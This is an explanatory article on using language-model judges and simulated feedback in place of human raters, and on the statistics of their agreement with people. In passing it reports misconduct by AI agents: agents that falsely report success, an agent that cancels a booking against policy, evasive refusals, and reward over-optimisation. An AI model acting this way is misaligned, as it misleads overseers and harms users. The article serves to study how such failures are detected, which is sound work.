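# Simulated human feedback as a stand-in for real users: when agreement with people is enough and when it fails

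## How simulated feedback replaces people, and the argument for it

Simulated human feedback is a language model's judgement of an AI system's output, used in place of a person's. Developers of chatbots, coding assistants and similar systems use it to compare systems and to train them to give better answers. Both jobs used to require large numbers of people. Some were users, who ask their own questions and are affected by the answers. Others were raters, whom a company or research group recruits to judge answers, usually to other people's questions. A feedback proxy is any automated source of judgements that replaces these people. The usual argument for a proxy is that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Whether that is enough depends on who the people were and what the feedback is for.

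*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where users upload a dataset with a question, receive two complete analyses from different language models, and pick one without knowing which model wrote which. One user asked for a survival analysis, a study of how long it takes until an event such as a death or a breakdown occurs. The user preferred the report by Claude Opus 4.6-Thinking, which had better charts than the rival report by GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers gave the same two reports to three other language models, and all three chose the GPT report. Two of them gave statistical reasons: the GPT report allowed for subjects whose event had not yet happened when the data ended, and it did not treat a non-significant difference as proof of no difference.

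Sun and colleagues hired no raters. A paid rater would have read both reports without having collected the data or needing the result, and could have sided with either the user or the three models. The models may well have been right about the statistics, but only the user knew what the report was for.

The user's verdict was a pairwise comparison, which judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Some studies also ask how much better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a participant asked an assistant when to set aside time for a presentation due the next day. One answer used stored facts about the participant, such as being most productive around noon, and the other did not. On a five-step scale with "about the same" in the middle, the participant rated the answer without the personal facts "much better". Feedback can also rate a single answer, either with a score,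 say from 1 to 10, or with a thumbs up or down, which carries only one bit of information. Pairwise comparison dominates the research, partly because models and people agree more closely on pairs than on scores, according to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). However, pairwise comparison produces a winner even when both answers are bad, unless the judge may reject both.

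Proxies also come in several kinds. The three models in the survival-analysis case acted as model judges, which are language models prompted to score an answer or choose between two. A simulated annotator is a model judge meant to reproduce raters' choices, including their variability. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) built its simulated annotators from 13 combinations of model and prompt to imitate the differences between people, then reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random to imitate people's inconsistency. A reward model learns from earlier preference labels to give any output a score, and a language model is then trained to produce outputs that score higher. A user simulator writes the user's messages in a conversation as a person might, and may rate the conversation afterwards.

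### How feedback trains a model

The model being trained is called the policy. It can already follow instructions before training on feedback begins. That training runs roughly as follows.

1. The policy writes two answers to each of many prompts. Dubois and colleagues used 10,000 prompts for this step.
2. A person or a proxy picks the better answer in each pair, and the pick becomes a label.
3. The developers fit a reward model to the labels, or use the labels directly.
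4. They adjust the policy so that its answers earn a higher reward.
5. They collect labels on the new policy's answers and go round again, if the budget allows.

The third step usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into a scale. If R(a) and R(b) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(a beats b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

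Equal rewards give each answer a 50 per cent chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the answer with the higher reward a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88 per cent. Fitting means choosing the R that makes the choices in the data most probable. Only differences between rewards matter, so the scale has no natural zero, and a high reward does not mean an answer is good in absolute terms.

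Papers in this literature commonly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the fourth step. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the reward while a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and trains the policy to make the answers that people or proxies preferred more likely. Past some point, the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse by the true standard, which researchers call over-optimisation.

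Evaluating with a proxy is a smaller commitment than training on one. In evaluation, the proxy judges finished answers, so a mistake misranks a system but doesn't change it. In training, the proxy's judgments change the policy, so it soon has to judge answers that its own earlier judgments helped shape.

Dubois and colleagues used proxies in both roles, training and testing a set of methods on simulated feedback. They repeated much of the work with human feedback and found that the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 (0.94 after removing the systems they had not trained themselves). That is good evidence for choosing a training method by simulation, which is the purpose they described for their simulator, but not yet for using the proxy to train the model that people will use.

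### Why developers use proxies, and since when

The plainest reason to use simulated feedback is that it costs less. Dubois and colleagues put the price of 1,000 human comparisons at $300, against $12 for the simulated annotators they used in evaluation and $6 for those they used in training. It is also faster, because when a developer changes the aim of training, a model can supply new labels without another round of recruiting. A model can also be more consistent, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong. When Dubois and colleagues compared single verdicts with the majority of three from the same source, human raters departed from the majority at a rate of 0.35 and a single GPT-4 prompt at a rate of 0.10. Older automatic measures were also cheap and repeatable, but Gu and colleagues explain that they mostly counted words shared with a reference text, which works badly for a story or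 a set of instructions.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced AI feedback into the training of assistants in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted a harmless assistant without collecting any human labels on harm. They wrote 16 short principles, one of which was to choose the answer that a wise and polite person would be more likely to give. First they had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and trained on the rewrites. They then ran the loop described above, but changed the second step. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a second language model received both as a multiple-choice question, along with one principle drawn at random. The probabilities that this second model gave to options A and B became the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness. The group added 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, fitted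 one reward model to the mixture, and used it to train the policy.

Crowdworkers then judged this assistant less harmful than one whose harm labels had come from people. Some of the gap may come from a change in instructions rather than from who supplied the labels. Bai and colleagues had gathered the human labels when raters tended to reward evasive refusals, but for the new test they told crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the request. They also pointed out that training on human feedback already used a stand-in, since the policy takes its reward from a model of people's choices rather than directly from people. AI feedback extends this substitution to the labels.

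By 2026 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had gone further. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes giving up the separate reward model for tasks whose answers no simple rule can check. The policy itself grades the answers against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, and training improves its grading along with its answering. DeepSeek reports that this takes only a minimal set of human annotations. But Anthropic still engages crowd workers for "preference selection", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5.

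### The substitution argument

A study that relies on a model judge typically reports only an agreement rate, the share of items on which the judge and people give the same verdict. That rate alone is not enough to conclude that a model's feedback can replace users' feedback. The full argument has seven premises. A developer who only wants to rank finished systems needs premises 1 to 5, but training requires all seven.

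1. Model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Well-known tests from the GPT-4 era put both rates at around 80 per cent, and the pattern recurs on other material at other levels. The simulated annotators that Dubois and colleagues used for evaluation matched the majority of three raters on 65 per cent of pairs. A further human rater, the held-out human baseline, managed 66. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a model judge decided whether answers broke a given rule; judge and annotators agreed 86.7 per cent of the time, roughly as well as the annotators agreed among themselves. Sometimes the model comes out ahead. With ties removed, annotators in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) agreed with two model judges 76.3 per cent of the time on average and with each other 65.1 per cent.

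2. Agreement between people is the right standard. No answer key exists for questions like which of two explanations is more helpful, so people's verdicts are all there is to check against. Developers already treat raters as interchangeable. If one leaves and another takes over, nobody throws away the labels, although the two would have differed on many pairs. A judge that differs from raters no more than they differ from each other is, for practical purposes, one more rater. People do not even match themselves: ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days and took the same side in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. To demand much more of a proxy would be to hold it to a standard that the people it replaces do not meet.

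3. The remaining disagreements fall on close comparisons, where a wrong label costs little. If two answers are nearly equal in worth, choosing the worse one loses almost nothing. Human disagreement does seem to gather there. Among the five annotators whom *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) takes as its human reference, 63 per cent of the pairs on which they differed set a tie against a definite choice. In the repeat test of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants stood by 74 per cent of their "much better" verdicts and only 59 per cent of their "slightly better" ones. And clear human verdicts against a judge can be rare. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, both annotators sided together against a given judge in fewer than 5 per cent of 175 pairs.

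4. The errors are scattered and do not lean one way. Scattered errors weaken a signal without turning it round. Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A, and a proxy reports a person's choice but reverses it at random with probability e. The proxy then picks A with probability ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½). At e = 0.25, the rate that Dubois and colleagues built into their training labels, an 80 per cent preference shrinks to 65 per cent. It stays on the same side of one half for any e below one half, and enough labels will bring it out again. The premise therefore has to exclude shared error, meaning mistakes that several judges make in the same direction, since more labels of that kind only repeat the mistake.

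5. The raters in the agreement study speak for the users. Much of what makes an answer good is common property: code should run, and an explanation should address the question. Raters can also take the user's side on request, as in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, where annotators had to say which system the user would find more satisfying. The test questions can stand in for real ones as well. Dubois and colleagues found that systems' simulated win rates on public test prompts tracked their win rates on 200 prompts from actual users almost perfectly (r² = 0.97), though this concerns what users ask and leaves open how they would judge the answers.

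6. A signal good enough to measure with is good enough to train on. Training asks the proxy for the same thing as evaluation does, namely which answer is better. It may even ask for less, because a reward model fitted to thousands of labels can smooth out errors in any one of them. Results with human judges at the end of the process lend support. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a model on the verdicts of a rubric-based judge without human annotation, and people preferred its creative writing to that of the untrained base model in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. So the proxy's signal carried something that people value, whether or not human labels would have carried more.

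7. The agreement still holds for the outputs that training produces. Researchers measure agreement on answers that exist before training begins, and training then changes the answers. Developers can keep the two close. Bai and colleagues used the same model to write the answer pairs and as the starting point for reinforcement learning, expecting that the policy's outputs would resemble the labelled ones at least in the early phases. Fresh labels in each round serve the same end. A model judge also depends less on old data than a reward model does, since a developer can hand it any new answer with the same instructions. Under DeepSeek's arrangement the judge trains alongside the policy, so its grading has a chance to improve as the answers become harder to grade.

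## What an agreement rate measures

Two judges can agree often because they find the same faults in the same answers, or because both approve almost everything they read. An agreement rate, also called percent agreement or exact match, does not distinguish between these cases. Premise 1 compares the agreement rate between a model and people with the rate among people.

### Agreement beyond chance

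Suppose a person and a model each sort 200 answers into acceptable and unacceptable. Each calls 180 of them acceptable, which is 90 per cent, and their verdicts match on 170, which is 85 per cent. If both had handed out their verdicts blindly at those rates, they would both have said "acceptable" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the answers and "unacceptable" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. So chance alone gives 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, measures how far the observed agreement gets from chance towards perfection:

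κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The value here is low because the two judges rarely rejected the same answers. Of their 170 matching verdicts, 165 were joint acceptances and only 5 were joint rejections. Each judge rejected 20 answers, and the other judge accepted 15 of those. The model would therefore be little help in finding the answers this person would reject.

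Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, here 1 − 0.15/0.18, or 0.17 again. Its advantage is that it works with more than two raters and with scores on a scale, where it can treat 7 against 8 as a smaller disagreement than 2 against 9. But a low alpha can exaggerate the problem. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector that compared three judge models, points out that judges who use different parts of a scale but rank the answers alike would get a low alpha and a high rank correlation. Their different use of the scale is a serious problem when applying a pass mark, but it does no harm when the scores are only used to choose the best system.

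Kappa can also mislead, because it can fall even when annotators agree more often. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two annotators read 120 customer-service conversations and judged whether the AI agent had followed company policy. They agreed on 65.0 per cent. After meeting to settle the criterion, they separately relabelled all the conversations and agreed on 74.2 per cent, but kappa fell slightly, from 0.317 to 0.306. Both annotators had started choosing "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from roughly 49 to 63 per cent and cancelled the gain. Another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, uses a lower estimate of chance agreement when one label dominates, and it rose from 0.315 to 0.595.

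The choice of coefficient matters a good deal. In the worked example above, AC1 is 0.82 and kappa is 0.17 for the same 200 pairs of verdicts. The coefficients differ in how much credit they give two judges for accepting the same answer when both accept nearly every answer, and no formula can settle how much credit is right. Kappa is the more useful warning when the rare verdict is the one that matters. The plain table of counts is better than either coefficient, but few papers print it.

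### Where the parity claim comes from

The figure of 80-odd per cent comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing, maths and coding. One question is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up is to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also judged pairs from the same set.

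Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the roughly 30,000 votes it had collected in a month. The voters were real users, but each judged their own conversation, so their votes can't be used to measure how often people agree with each other. The claim that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as they agree with each other therefore rests on MT-Bench and its raters.

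| Votes compared | GPT-4 with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench first turn, no ties | 85% of 859 | 81% of 479 |
| MT-Bench first turn, with ties | 66% of 1,343 | 63% of 721 |
| MT-Bench second turn, no ties | 85% of 864 | 82% of 474 |
| MT-Bench second turn, with ties | 66% of 1,325 | 67% of 707 |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 87% of 1,944 | – |
| Chatbot Arena, with ties | 64% of 3,066 | – |

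Random verdicts would agree 50 per cent of the time without ties and 33 per cent with them. People usually quote the first row.

The no-tie figure depends on what counted as a tie. Model judges of that period tended to favour whichever answer they read first, so Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 every pair twice, with the order swapped, and recorded a win only if the same answer won both times. If the verdict flipped, they recorded a tie. This sensibly stops an answer from winning on position alone, but it also means that the no-tie figure leaves out every case where GPT-4's verdict flipped, along with those where GPT-4 or the person called a tie outright. In the first turn, that leaves 859 of 1,343 comparisons. The rounded totals imply that GPT-4 and the person agreed on only about a third of the other 484.

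Raters, unlike GPT-4, were not shown each pair again in reverse order, and their instructions asked them to use the tie button sparingly. If a rater was torn but picked one anyway, that vote stayed in the data, while GPT-4's verdicts on close pairs were often dropped. The 85 and 81 per cent therefore come from sets of items filtered in different ways, and the four-point gap cannot show that GPT-4 agrees with people more often than people agree with each other. With ties restored, GPT-4 is three points ahead in the first turn and one point behind in the second, which supports saying only that it agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other.

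The same study shows that leaving out ties can make a weaker judge look almost as good as a stronger one. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first 65.0 per cent of the time, and Claude-v1 only 23.8 per cent. Yet on the Arena votes without ties, Claude agreed with users 84 per cent of the time and GPT-4 87 per cent. Leaving out ties had removed more than half of Claude's comparisons. With ties included, agreement fell to 53 per cent for Claude and 64 per cent for GPT-4.

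There is a further subtlety in how Zheng and colleagues count agreement, and they explain it themselves. Say three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, a rate of one third. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two people out of three. A judge that reliably picks the popular answer can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, without outdoing the typical rater. Measured against the majority vote instead, in the first turn without ties, GPT-4 scored 85 per cent and individual raters 90. That comparison flatters the raters, whose own votes helped to make the majority. (Whether people's agreement is the right bar in the first place is the subject of premise 2.)

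Newer judges agree with people about as often as earlier ones did. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, with built-in reasoning switched off where a model had it. The judges agreed with 79 to 85 per cent of the human votes when pairs that people had called ties were left out. Kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. The researchers attribute the difference to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. With two possible verdicts and a 50 per cent chance rate, 85 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The researchers quote a kappa of 0.48 and assume a one-third chance rate, which together imply an observed agreement of about 65 per cent. That is almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found with ties included, so a good part of the drop probably comes from including ties when calculating kappa.

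Judges now change their verdicts less often when the order of the two answers is swapped. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for this, and the median judge changed its verdict on 9 per cent of MT-Bench pairs. GPT-4 changed its verdict on 35 per cent of pairs in 2023, but on a harder test, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

A judge's agreement with itself is easy to measure because it requires no people, but it is also easy to mistake for quality. Im ran 2,160 conversations on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask an AI agent to change flight bookings or shop orders. The benchmark scores each conversation by checking the final database and the actions the task required against a stored correct result. Im also had GPT-4.1-mini read each transcript twice and pass or fail it each time. The judge's two verdicts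 matched 98.2 per cent of the time, but the judge matched the benchmark's scoring only 56.2 per cent of the time.

In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a reservation, and the agent cancelled it even though the airline's policy did not allow it. The conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and the judge passed it. The benchmark failed it because the database was wrong. Most of the judge's errors were of this kind. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and it failed 17 that the benchmark passed.

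The judge passed about 96 per cent of conversations overall, based on those counts. Two judges who each passed 96 per cent at random would agree about 92 per cent of the time, which makes 98.2 per cent much less impressive. Kappa between the judge and the benchmark, calculated from the same counts, is about 0.07.

The benchmark's scoring is also imperfect. Im and a colleague at the same company labelled 120 of the conversations by hand, without seeing any automatic verdict. On whether the agent had handled the task correctly, the benchmark matched the final human labels 81.8 per cent of the time and the judge 58.4 per cent, after weighting the sample to represent the full set. Passing every conversation unread would have scored 56.8 per cent. The 98.2 per cent figure could not have revealed how poorly the judge did. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 73.7 per cent on the same sample,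 so the poor result is partly due to the first judge being a small and ageing model.

Position bias produces the same combination. A judge that always chose the first answer would give perfectly repeatable results. Norman and colleagues found a milder version in the small model Qwen 3 8B. It scored 0.992 for repeatability but favoured one position about 69 per cent of the time when it saw each pair in both orders.

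Repeatability varies more than these two cases suggest. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge scored lists of facts five times, and between 86 and 90 per cent of the items got the same score in all five runs. Scores for reconstructed tables were less repeatable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports that three identical scorings all agreed in 68.6 per cent of cases and picked the same best version or versions for only 16 of 39 tables. Taking a majority vote over repeated trials reduces this inconsistency. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that a majority vote needs 11 trials on average to recover, with 95 per cent probability, the verdict that 50 trials would give. However, more trials only bring out the verdict the judge usually gives, so if it usually passes polite conversations, a majority vote will pass them too.

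Testing a judge's validity means checking what its verdicts depend on. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires a judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality in question alone, and to change it when a small edit alters that quality. Agreement rates do not test either condition. The same paper found that predictors using only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 67.4 per cent of MT-Bench's human votes, so a judge could match two votes in three without assessing the content. This does not prove that the human voters ignored substance, because style and substance often go together in real answers.

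### Rare failures

Overall agreement is least informative when the fault being sought is rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools and uses model judges to look for faults in their output. Each of the 21 judges looks for one fault, such as a factual error or a mishandled safety concern. All 21 judges assessed each of 2,482 synthetic test cases, giving about 52,000 verdicts, of which 4,002 flagged a fault. On review, 24 of those flags were correct, a precision of 0.6 per cent.

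False alarms made up less than 8 per cent of the evaluators' verdicts. If the evaluators missed few real faults, they would have agreed with a careful reviewer about 92 per cent of the time, a higher rate than any on MT-Bench. An analyst would still have had to read about 167 flags to find one real problem. An evaluator that never flagged anything would have agreed with the reviewer even more often, because nearly every case was fine.

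Rohlfs and colleagues then chose a judge model separately for each evaluator and rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear, material failures counted. For 16 of the 21 evaluators, they also ran the judge three to five times and flagged a case only if it failed every run. Flags dropped to 88, of which 43 were right, so precision rose to 48.9 per cent. The two precision figures are not perfectly comparable, because the team checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and all the new ones by hand, and it had tuned the evaluators on the same test cases. Neither problem could plausibly explain an eightyfold difference. The new evaluators caught all 570 cases that the team had written to be blatant failures, but nobody measured how well they catch moderate ones.

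*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for tau2-bench conversations in which the agent had falsely reported success. When the strongest judge was limited to flagging 5 per cent of conversations, it found 6 per cent of these cases, about the same as flagging at random. A simple classifier trained on word statistics found 51 per cent.

Im's hand-labelled sample contained 11 conversations in which the agent had changed the database when policy forbade it. The GPT-4.1-mini judge passed all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6. When Im also gave Sol the policy document, it caught all 11, but it failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators had found entirely correct. A rule that made no use of a language model, and simply compared whether a change should have happened with whether one did, caught all 11 and failed 2 of the 55. (The rule needs someone to specify the first of those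 facts in advance, which the judge does not.)

### The same statistic on different tasks

Agreement also depends heavily on what the judge has to decide. It is highest when the judge checks facts against a list. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models about facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A judge given both answers decided whether a response included all, some or none of them. Agreement is lower when the judge applies a rubric that calls for some expertise. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three attorneys and three model judges mark 341 pass-or-fail criteria on answers to legal research questions. Agreement is lowest of the three when the judge picks the better of two open-ended answers with no reference to check against.

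| Task | Study | Judges' agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall, answers supplied | Pan and colleagues | 90.1–93.4% | 0.82–0.88 |
| Legal rubric, pass or fail | Drozdov and colleagues | 86.5–87.4% | 0.71–0.73 |
| Open-ended preference | Norman and colleagues | 78.8–85.1% (human ties left out) | 0.38–0.51 |

The percentages span about 15 points, while kappa ranges from 0.38 to 0.88. Agreement is highest on questions that already have a written correct answer. Premise 2 relies on people's verdicts as a standard because many questions have no such answer. The strongest results are therefore the least informative about the questions where a stand-in for human judgement is most needed.

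The legal study's results support parity between the model judges and the attorneys, but not the judges' superiority. The judges' scores look better than the attorneys' own 83.4 per cent (kappa 0.644), but the two may not be comparable. The judges' scores measure agreement with the attorney majority, while the results table gives the attorneys' score as agreement between pairs of attorneys. (The text of the paper describes the same 83.4 per cent as agreement with the majority.) If the table is right, then with three voters the average attorney matched the majority about 92 per cent of the time, own vote included, which is higher than any judge's score. The unit of counting also matters. Drozdov and colleagues count a whole answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, and on that measure the judge they selected agreed with the majority on 86.7 per cent of answers, against 87.9 per cent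 for the attorneys.

A judge's agreement rate on one task does not carry over to another. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with MT-Bench's human votes 84.1 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 84.8 per cent of the time. Anyone choosing between them on that evidence would have taken the cheaper one. But on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Llama scored 66.4 per cent and Opus 95.6. An agreement rate may also stop holding when the judge model changes. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97 to 11 per cent in one day. The team investigated and found that only the measurement had changed.

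Premise 1 is therefore true of particular judges on particular tasks. For ordinary preferences between chatbot answers, there is decent evidence of rough parity, provided the comparison treats ties the same way on both sides. That evidence doesn't justify a developer citing "over 80 per cent agreement" for a judge that has to catch forbidden refunds or unsafe advice to a child. That judge needs to be tested on the kind of case it will handle, with enough real failures in the sample to count how many it finds.

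## Disagreement between people as the standard

Under Premise 2, a judge counts as being as good as a person if it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, and it looks better than a person if it agrees more often. But a judge can exceed that rate just by picking the popular answer, as with the votes A, A and B in the previous section.

### Why the popular answer scores so well

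Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A, the more popular answer, and the rest prefer B. Two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random person with probability p. At p = 0.75, two people agree 62.5 per cent of the time, and the judge agrees with a random person 75 per cent of the time.

The judge agrees with people exactly as often as an ordinary member of the majority does, so its score shows no special insight. The three quarters of people who prefer A each agree with a random person 75 per cent of the time. The other quarter agree only 25 per cent of the time, which lowers the human average to 62.5 per cent. If p is the share of people in the majority, the judge's lead over the human average is (2p − 1)(1 − p). This lead is zero when people are unanimous or evenly split, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage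 points when p = 0.75.

People disagree more on some pairs in a benchmark than on others, so the best score a judge could get depends on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs. In each row below, people agree with each other 81 per cent of the time, as they did on MT-Bench.

| How the votes split | People with each other | Best possible judge |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair splits 89.4 to 10.6 | 81% | 89% |
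| 24% of pairs split evenly, the rest 95 to 5 | 81% | 84% |
| 38% of pairs split evenly, the rest are unanimous | 81% | 81% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. GPT-4's 85 per cent on MT-Bench would be four points below the best possible score if the top row applied, and GPT-4 could have reached it only by luck if the bottom row did. The 81 per cent figure alone isn't enough to determine which row applies.

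If the two rates came from the same pairs, a higher rate for the judge would show that it picks the popular answer more reliably than a single person does. Whether that makes it a better judge depends on why people disagree. If they are all trying to judge the same thing and make random errors, the popular answer is usually closer to correct, and the judge is more accurate than a typical person. If they want different things, the minority has made no mistake, and the judge's higher rate shows only that it can predict what the majority prefers.

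### Scoring a person the way researchers score the judge

Researchers often compare a judge with the pooled verdict of several raters, but compare individual raters only with each other. This favours the judge, because pooling reduces the effect of individual quirks. A held-out human baseline corrects this by comparing each rater in turn with the pooled ratings of the others.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies this baseline to three software-engineering benchmarks. In the first, three people rated each of 1,163 summaries of Java or Python code for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. In the second, six volunteers rated 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change in code, for how well they explained what had changed and why. In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. Earlier studies had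 released the individual ratings and the scores of their best model judge, which was GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

The six volunteers often disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 4, they all gave the same score to only 8.5 per cent of commit messages for "what" and 21 per cent for "why". On roughly half the messages, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart.

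The table gives Krippendorff's alpha over all items for five of the nine combinations of task, language and criterion. The held-out person is compared with the median of the other raters, and each model is compared with the median of all the raters.

| Task | People with each other | Held-out person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary adequacy, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
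| Summary adequacy, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Commit message, "what" | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message, "why" | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The original judges scored higher than people on "why" (0.75 against 0.69) and readability (0.28 against 0.23) under the usual comparison. When they were compared with the held-out person instead, the person scored higher in all nine combinations, although the differences for "why" and readability were not statistically significant.

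The three 2026 models fell significantly below the held-out person in all nine. Surprisingly, they also did not consistently improve on the older judges, and on "why" all three did clearly worse than GPT-4. A more capable model therefore does not automatically match a given group of raters more closely. The lower agreement need not reflect a poorer understanding of code, because He and colleagues reused the prompts that had worked best for the older judges, and alpha also drops when a judge uses the scale differently from the raters.

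He and colleagues also tried two methods that combine several calls to a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. Both scored higher than the held-out person on readability (0.52 and 0.46), but not by a statistically significant margin. On "why", one of them scored −0.04.

### The apparent lead on contested items

Judges often seem to agree with human raters more than a held-out person does on the items people dispute most, but this comparison alone is inconclusive for such items. The clearest case is content adequacy, on summaries that the three raters all scored differently. GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the held-out person's was close to zero, a gap of 0.43 in both languages.

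He and colleagues found that a human can produce the same gap. They put one of the three raters in the judge's place and used the other two as the human baseline, counting a summary as contested if those two disagreed about it. The human "judge" led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries and against the same two raters.

The third rater's lead comes from how the researchers chose the items. If they pick summaries because two people disagreed about them, those two people will show low agreement on those summaries, however skilled they are. The third rater's scores, whether from a human or a model, played no part in the choice, so the selection doesn't lower that rater's agreement.

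The same effect inflates human agreement on unanimous messages. If all six volunteers gave a message the same score, a held-out volunteer necessarily matches the rest. When He and colleagues used only the other five volunteers' scores to select unanimous messages, the held-out volunteer's alpha fell from 1 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 still scored significantly lower.

The case for the judge is strongest on contested "why" ratings, where GPT-4 reached 0.63, compared with 0.40 for people with each other and 0.57 for the held-out person. Its 0.06 lead over the held-out person was not significant, and it shrank to 0.03 when one group of three volunteers selected the messages and a separate group supplied the baseline. When He and colleagues compared GPT-4 with individual volunteers instead of a pooled rating, it kept a small but significant lead of 0.07. GPT-4 therefore did about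 as well as another volunteer on these messages, which is enough to satisfy premise 2.

Human-Ceiling Agreement, proposed by He and colleagues, summarises in a single number how close the judge's ratings are to each person's. A judge gets 0 if it is as far from people as a random scorer would be, and 1 if it is as close to them as they are to each other. Items count for more when people are much closer to each other than a random scorer would be to them. If all five scores on a scale are equally common, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 gets a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 gets 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 gets 0. A judge that gives the first two items a 4 has closed 60 per cent of the weighted gap between random scoring and human agreement.

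On this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.87 for "why" and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.79 for "what". Several judges scored above 1 on readability, but He and colleagues do not treat that as superhuman judgement, because the students' ratings were so scattered that the random scorer was already close to the human reference.

### The alternative annotator test

A baseline shows how far a judge falls short of a person, but not how much of a shortfall to accept. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that ends in a yes or a no. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. For verdicts that fall into categories, it works like this:

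1. Leave one rater out.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same verdict as the judge, and the share who gave the same verdict as the left-out rater.
3. Calculate how often the judge's share is at least as high as the rater's, and how often the rater's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the rater's rate, because human verdicts cost more. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
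5. Give the judge a win over this rater if its rate is significantly higher than the rater's reduced rate.
6. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

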